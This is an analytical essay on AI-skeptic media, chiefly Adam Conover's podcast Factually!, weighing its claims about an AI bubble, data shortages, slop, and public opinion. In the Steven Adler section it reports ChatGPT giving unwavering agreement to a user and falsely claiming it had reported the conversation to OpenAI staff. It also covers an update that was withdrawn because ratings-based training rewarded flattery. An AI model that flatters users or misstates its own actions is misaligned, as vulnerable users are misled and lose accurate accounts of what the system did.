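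Anthropic's much smaller losses make it harder to argue that losses like OpenAI's are inevitable in the industry. By Dina's figures, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. The two companies count some sales differently, but that difference would not explain so large a gap in losses.

### Who pays for the data centers

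Most of the money at stake belongs to companies that were already rich. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of as much as $828 billion for planned 2026 capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. In 2024, *Factually!* had spoken of "tens of billions," which Alphabet alone now spends in a quarter.

These companies have long produced more cash than they could easily use. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, even though the company made an operating profit of $40.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Both can be true because Alphabet pays for a data center as it builds it, but spreads the cost over many years when it calculates profit. Meta's free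 cash flow also went negative, but the company isn't about to run out of money, since it holds more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

Rough arithmetic shows why investors worry. If the whole $828 billion buys equipment that lasts six years, that equipment loses $138 billion in value each year. If half of every dollar of AI revenue goes on electricity, staff and other costs, the companies need about $276 billion in extra revenue every year to break even on a single year's spending, and they spend again the following year. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $108 billion a year.

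Plenty of AI revenue goes to other companies, however. Google Cloud's sales more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, with a healthy profit margin. In late 2025, Zitron guessed that large cloud companies were each making no more than a billion or two a quarter from AI. Not all of Google Cloud's growth comes from AI, but that guess now looks much too low. Luke Lango, an analyst Gerut quotes, called Alphabet's trouble a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand. But AI companies are big cloud customers, so some of this demand is paid for with money from their investors.

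Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's total for five companies, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to data centers. Nobody can judge yet whether these commitments will pay off, so that part of the bubble claim is unresolved. But the word "bursting" in the episode's title was wrong, because growth continued for more than two years after July 2024.

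### Running out of data

The third complaint on *Factually!* was almost certainly based on "Will we run out of data?", a study by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI that made the news that June, though the show didn't name it. They estimated that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public, human-written text, after adjusting for quality and repetition. Based on the growth in training sets, they projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

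A simple calculation roughly reproduces this. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the total. If training sets grow 2.4 times a year, they will be 20 times larger, and reach the total, in about three and a half years, around the end of 2027.

Villalobos and colleagues thought developers might keep improving AI by using text written by AI, using other kinds of data, or training models to learn more from each word. Zitron was more pessimistic. In November 2025, he told Bateman that high-quality data was running out, that the models "aren't getting better," and that they would stay more or less as they were.

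That was a bad prediction. In "Perplexity and Intelligence" (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text on average. In "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026), METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would have suggested a slowdown.

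The unseen text was OpenAI's own code, so the result may not carry over fully to other writing. It also doesn't measure how much fresh human text remains, and the companies don't publish what they train on. Epoch's forecast could still come true, but it mattered to the bubble argument only because a shortage was supposed to stall progress, which hasn't happened so far.

### Unreliable products

The complaint about Google was fair when the show made it. In May 2024, Google began putting AI summaries above its search results, and some of them recommended putting glue on pizza or eating rocks. The glue advice came from a joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from the satirical site The Onion.

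In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news and still found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Companies have since replaced those models, so the percentage is out of date.

So the claim that AI makes mistakes has held up, but not the claim that it's useless. Zitron has also set an impossible standard for changing his mind. In Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered* (2026), he told the technology journalist Eric Newcomer that AI companies would have to eliminate every hallucination (a made-up answer that a model presents as fact). He also said OpenAI had conceded that hallucinations were mathematically guaranteed. OpenAI's 2025 paper on the subject, however, argues that a model can avoid a false answer by responding "I don't know."

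### Zitron's case in 2026

In that interview, recorded in June, Zitron's core claim was that "there is no ROI [return on investment] in AI." He argued that cheap subscriptions hide the real cost. By his calculation, a subscriber could use between $8 and $13.50 worth of tokens for every dollar paid, so people were judging AI at a price that couldn't last. He expected customers to balk once companies charged them for each token. His example was Uber, which had used up its annual AI budget in four months and then limited each engineer to $1,500 a month.

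Newcomer's best reply was that customers get angry about a price increase because they want the product. He had covered Uber when it was losing money and critics said it depended on subsidized rides. Uber raised its prices, many customers stayed, and it eventually made a profit. He added that a given level of AI ability gets cheaper over time, as older models fall in price and competitors copy them.

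Zitron answered that Uber had burned only about $32 billion in its history, and that newer models use more tokens for each task, which can cancel out a lower price per token. He is right about the difference in scale. But his own example supports Newcomer's side, because a company that allows $1,500 a month per engineer is prepared to pay several times the price of a $200 subscription. He also calculates the subsidy using the price AI companies charge for tokens, not what the tokens cost to produce.

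Most of what has happened since then supports Newcomer's view. Zitron said Anthropic had switched its business customers to per-token pricing that spring. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, which was slower than the 144% growth of the quarter before but not a sign of a customer revolt. In November the company raised more than $100 billion by selling shares to the public. Zitron had also said in June that Anthropic was losing as much money as OpenAI, but the third-quarter results contradict this.

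Another of his predictions looks better. He expected that whichever company went public first would make it harder for the other. Dina reports that OpenAI is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round and may have to list its shares below the $1.25 trillion valuation it wants.

Zitron admitted to Newcomer that he "definitely flubbed how quickly it would end." By 20 November, Zitron (2026) was objecting in *Bursting Bubbles* to the saying that being early is the same as being wrong. He has a point that a bubble can do more damage the longer it lasts, but a forecast of collapse that gives no date can never be proved wrong.

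Bateman had more usefully asked him whether someone has to think the technology is bad to believe in the bubble. They don't, since investors in Britain's railways in the 1840s lost fortunes on a technology that worked, and so did investors in internet companies around 2000. Zitron would have a stronger argument if he relied on the spending figures and stopped insisting that AI can't do much. The writer Nick Heer, whom Tsai also quotes, complains that Zitron routinely opposes both the economic case for AI and the idea that it's useful.

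### The business of slop

Jason Koebler's 2025 episode covered people who make money from AI without building it. Headgum promised "the bizarre details of the A.I. slop economy," which Koebler had spent the previous year reporting for 404 Media. In an August 2024 article, he traced many of Facebook's strange AI pictures to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines who had learned the trade from YouTube tutorials. Meta, Facebook's owner, was paying them through a bonus program for popular posts. A picture of a train made of leaves earned its maker several hundred dollars.

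Slop is profitable because each post costs almost nothing to make. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a picture costs one cent to make and one in 10,000 earns $400. The average picture then earns four cents, so it makes sense to post as many as possible and let the platform's recommendation system find the winner. A human illustrator can't compete that way. Zitron's idea of the "rot economy" fits this case better than it fits OpenAI, because the platform profits from users' attention whether or not they value what they see.

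In 2024, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied more than 100 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images. They found that the images had received hundreds of millions of reactions, comments and shares. Facebook showed one of the images 40 million times. Many commenters didn't seem to realize that the pictures were artificial, and some of the pages belonged to scammers.

In November 2025, the video software company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and watched the first 500 short videos the site offered. It classed 104 of them, or 21%, as AI slop. Kapwing also found 278 popular channels that posted only AI slop, and estimated that together they earned about $117 million a year.

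Slop takes up much less of people's attention than its volume suggests. The marketing firm Graphite ran 65,000 English-language web articles through an AI detector in 2025 and classed about half of the newest ones as AI-written, but people wrote most of the articles that ranked in Google's results. In November 2025, the music service Deezer said 34% of the songs it received each day were entirely AI-generated. Those songs accounted for about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70% of their plays to be fraudulent, generated by bots to collect royalties.

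## How does the show compare with other AI-skeptic media, and how did it treat disagreement?

Several guests on *Factually!* have outlets of their own, including Jason Koebler, who discussed slop on the show. Koebler's 404 Media has a news site and a podcast, Emily Bender hosts *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* with the sociologist Alex Hanna, and Ed Zitron hosts *Better Offline*. They also appear on each other's shows. Bender and Hanna discussed their book *The AI Con* with Samantha Cole, another 404 Media founder, on the outlet's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*. Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites, joined Conover for a news roundup, Headgum's *Boomers Are Wealth Hoarders, the AI Revolt, and California’s Cursed Governor’s Race*.

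The same argument on three of these podcasts may come from one person's research, so the repetition adds less support than it seems to.

### Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000

Bender and Hanna started in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. Bender had found a long blog post about whether machines could learn how to behave, and thought that rebutting it in writing would be too tiring. She suggested treating it like the bad films in *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television series in which a man and his robot friends sit through a film and make fun of it. Bender told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, that she had never seen the series. The blog post took up three episodes.

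The hosts read out a company's announcement or a research paper on a live video stream, stopping to object, and later release the recording as a podcast. They finish with "Fresh AI Hell," a quick run through smaller items. For Hendrix, they saved a consultant's proposal to update Einstein's equation to E = mc² + AI, to which people had replied that this was correct if AI equals zero.

There is serious work behind the jokes. In a 2021 paper led by Deborah Raji, Bender, Hanna and their colleagues argued that a benchmark (a standard test for AI) can't measure general ability, because any test contains only the tasks that somebody chose to put in it. They compared this to a *Sesame Street* story in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything and finds that a door marked "everything else" leads outside.

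Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Uber for Military Surveillance (with Niamh McIntyre)* (2026) is a good example of the method. The episode criticized a 2023 blog post about responsible AI from Appen, which sells training data. McIntyre, a reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, had found that Somali refugees in Kenya were transcribing audio for Appen without knowing who the client was. Appen sold Somali data sets to US military units, so some refugees were unknowingly working for a military active in the war in their country. This makes Appen's talk of helping the world communicate look very bad.

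But Bender also dismissed Appen's statement that broad human feedback reduces hallucinations and bias as "simply not true." OpenAI had tested a similar claim in 2022, when it trained GPT-3 further with human feedback. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, the new model made up information 21% of the time, down from 41%. OpenAI found no improvement in bias, so Bender was right about bias but wrong about hallucinations.

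Hanna told Hendrix that they don't have to celebrate the technology before criticizing it, because it already has many admirers. That's fair enough for a comedy program, but a collection of the industry's worst claims can't show how good its best products are. A listener who relied on it would have been badly prepared for the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026.

### Better Offline and 404 Media

*Better Offline*, which began on the iHeart network in February 2024, mixes interviews with long monologues in which Zitron goes through AI companies' costs and revenue. Because he gives numbers, other people can check his claims, as Dan Luu did when he showed that Zitron was wrong about Meta.

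Four journalists from Motherboard, Vice's technology site, founded 404 Media in August 2023. They mostly report on what people do with technology. One story covered a small publisher that shut down after 22 years and called a flood of AI-written submissions the final straw. Stories like that don't depend on forecasts, so later progress in AI can't refute them.

| | *Factually!* | *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* | *Better Offline* | 404 Media |
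|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Long interviews, some scripted monologues | Hosts read industry texts aloud and mock them | Monologues and interviews | News articles and a podcast |
| Expertise | Comedian who relies on guests | Linguist and sociologist | Public relations and technology writing | Reporting |
| Main target | Varies with the guest, often technology companies | Exaggerated claims and harm to workers | AI companies' finances | Misuse of technology by companies and individuals |
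| Funding | Advertising and listeners' donations | Merchandise, and live shows that raise money for DAIR | Advertising, alongside Zitron's paid newsletter | Subscriptions and advertising |
| Existential risk | Mostly rejects it, but has invited people who worry about it | Treats it as hype | Dismisses it, since Zitron expects AI to stall | Seldom a subject |

Apple lists *Factually!* as "an investigative comedy interview podcast," but Conover mostly interviews people who have done the investigating. He can't check Zitron's accounts or Bender's linguistics during a conversation, whereas a reporter at 404 Media can hold a story until the documents arrive.

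In return, Conover can reach people who subscribed for episodes on other subjects, such as microplastics or workers' rights. He can also invite opponents more easily than Bender and Hanna, who usually deal with the other side in writing. Bender told Hendrix that the people they mocked had mostly stayed silent. In late 2025 Conover interviewed two people from outside this circle, who each disagreed with a different part of his 2023 monologue, "A.I. is B.S."

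### Steven Adler on safety

Conover had called the fear of superintelligent machines a fantasy. Steven Adler, who spent four years at OpenAI and led product safety there, takes that fear seriously. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and that no lab had worked out how to make AI do what people intend.

In Headgum's *An AI Safety Expert Explains the Dangers of AI with Steven Adler*, Conover and Adler discussed AI's dangers and the best prospects for living alongside it. Headgum introduced the episode with the wrongful-death lawsuits against companies like OpenAI, writing that their product "drives users to suicide," which the families allege and OpenAI denies. In the best-known case, from August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old say ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI responded that the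 chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The estimate counts vulnerable people who confide in ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. About one in 20 American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will have many suicidal users.

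Adler has published better evidence of how a chatbot can make things worse. For his October 2025 essay "Practical Tips for Reducing Chatbot Psychosis," he studied the messages of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had convinced over three weeks that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Adler ran about 200 of ChatGPT's replies through detection software that OpenAI had helped develop, and more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI's staff, which it could not do.

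This sort of failure doesn't fit clearly on either side of the dispute between people worried about present harm and people worried about extinction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had unintentionally made ChatGPT praise almost anything. The company partly blamed its use of users' thumbs-up ratings in training, which rewarded flattery because people tend to approve of it.

People who fear extinction from AI worry that much more capable machines will have the same basic fault, which is that they were trained toward something slightly different from what their makers wanted. Many steps separate flattery from extinction, and the lawsuits provide no evidence about the later ones. But it's hard to treat the chatbot cases as a scandal and also call research on the underlying fault a distraction.

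### Ethan Mollick on usefulness

Ethan Mollick came on the show on 31 December 2025 to challenge Conover's skepticism. He disagrees with Conover's view that AI products barely work. In a July 2025 WBUR radio interview, *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?*, he complained that people talk too much about possible catastrophes, such as extinction, and too little about making the technology work for them.

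Mollick teaches at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and bases his published case on experiments. In "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and their colleagues gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a set of 18 tasks, such as proposing a new shoe and planning how to market it, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 40% higher. On another task, chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer.

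Two years later, "The Cybernetic Teammate" reported on a similar experiment that the same researchers ran with 776 Procter & Gamble employees. Individuals with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it.

These results, from a model released in early 2023, are strong evidence against the claim that the technology barely works. But they don't answer Conover's complaint about employers. If one person can now do the work of two, a company may keep only one, which would worry a union negotiator more than a useless product would. The task that GPT-4 got wrong also supports the skeptics' warnings, because the consultants had trouble telling when to ignore the model.

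Mollick told WBUR's listeners to expect a near future in which "everything will change all at once." Eleven weeks after interviewing him on *Factually!*, Conover brought back Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly. Headgum called their essay "rational and evidence-based" and complained that most answers to questions about the existential threat were "completely hypothetical." The episode's title put "existential risk" in scare quotes and billed the conversation as a debunking. So although Conover had interviewed critics of his position, the show still presented existential risk as a myth when its own guests disagreed about it.

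### The World sponsorship

In May 2025, Conover did a paid promotion for World, formerly Worldcoin, a company Sam Altman co-founded. World makes the Orb, a metal sphere that scans people's eyes and gives them a digital proof that they are human. The argument for it is that people will need such proof online as AI fakes become more common. TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* reports that World aimed to verify 50 million people by the end of 2025 and ultimately everyone alive. It offers people free cryptocurrency, worth about $50 in the United States, to sign up.

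World launched in the United States around the start of May, and Conover posted a video promoting the Orb. Viewers were appalled, and he soon deleted it. Garbage Day's *Sam Altman wants your eyeballs* (2025) called the promotion "an embarrassing misfire" for someone who had spent years railing against AI and cryptocurrency. The science writer Rebecca Watson made a critical video titled "Adam Conover Ruins His Own Reputation."

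Later that month Conover released an apology, "Why I Became a Crypto Shill." According to The A.V. Club's *Adam Conover apologizes for becoming a "crypto shill"*, he thanked his critics, said he was "humiliated," and admitted he didn't really know why he had made the video. One guess was that he had felt smarter than World and thought he could quietly mock the company while taking its money.

Conover announced that he would not take the money, then spent most of the video attacking World. He drew on the same MIT Technology Review investigation his critics had cited to describe how World's representatives had paid villagers in poor communities very little to have their eyes scanned. He called the Orb "the creepiest tech product Silicon Valley has ever produced."

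The affair shows that a fee could get Conover to advertise something he would normally have criticized. The investigation had been public since 2022, so a little of his usual research would have been enough to dissuade him. Newspapers try to separate their advertising staff from their reporters to prevent this, but Conover both reports and appears in the advertisements. His refusal of the money is weak evidence of his independence, since by then keeping it would have done him more damage.

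Conover's deal with World did not change his opinions about AI or soften his coverage. He had attacked Altman's industry for two years before the deal, and on 28 May he released the interview in which Karen Hao discussed OpenAI as a kind of religion.

Conover's audience is a more likely source of bias. His website asks for support on Patreon, where fans make regular payments. Ground News, a news comparison service, sponsored Headgum's *AI Is Making You Dumber*. Many of the people he depends on came to him for skepticism. They punished him within days for being too kind to a technology company, but they would be much less likely to complain if he were unfair to one.

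Other skeptics have similar incentives. Bender told Hendrix in 2023 that a journalist had pointed out to her that nobody gets paid to combat AI hype, while many people get paid to produce it. The industry still has vastly more money, but skeptics now get paid too, as Bender and Hanna sell a book and Zitron sells subscriptions. Zitron has also earned money from the industry, since Wired reported in 2025 that his public relations firm had represented AI companies.

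AI companies continue to court people like Conover. In August 2026, OpenAI took a group of online creators to a luxury retreat in New York's Hudson Valley, with beekeeping and farm-to-table dinners. Sataua (2026) describes the backlash in *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead*.

### "Welp, everyone HATES A.I."

Conover gave that title to a video he released on 4 June 2026. The podcast version appears to be Factually!'s *Here's Proof EVERYONE hates A.I.*, whose summary begins "Everyone besides tech CEOs has been saying it" and adds that the CEOs are starting to say it too. For the roundup with Merchant, Headgum greeted the "growing cultural rejection of AI" with a "whew!" Siding with popular opinion is unusual for Conover, who became known for telling people that popular beliefs were wrong.

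"Everyone" is an exaggeration, but he is right about the direction of public opinion. "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys, and its title holds for all five.

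The reasons people give for disliking AI fit Conover's views less well. Our World in Data also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Conover had dismissed that fear, so a good part of the public seems to dislike AI for a reason his show has argued against.

People who dislike AI may also use it every day. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos, found that the videos were more often about adopting AI than resisting it and dealt mostly with immediate, personal matters.

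People disagree about who turned the public against AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex." "Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who warns that AI could cause human extinction. Skeptics like Conover could claim, with about as much evidence, that they were the ones who changed public opinion.

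In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still about half in 2025. Conover's monologue came out during that eight-month rise, but in the same period millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, the pause letter was in the news, and Hollywood's writers went on strike. To find the monologue's effect, someone would have to follow people who watched it and similar people who didn't.

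Bender was careful about claiming a much smaller effect for her podcast with Hanna. The two had objected that the "Sparks" study of GPT-4 cited a 1994 letter defending the idea of racial differences in intelligence, and the study's lead author removed the citation. When Hanna brought this up with Hendrix, Bender said she couldn't credit their podcast with the removal, because she had also been complaining about the citation on Twitter.
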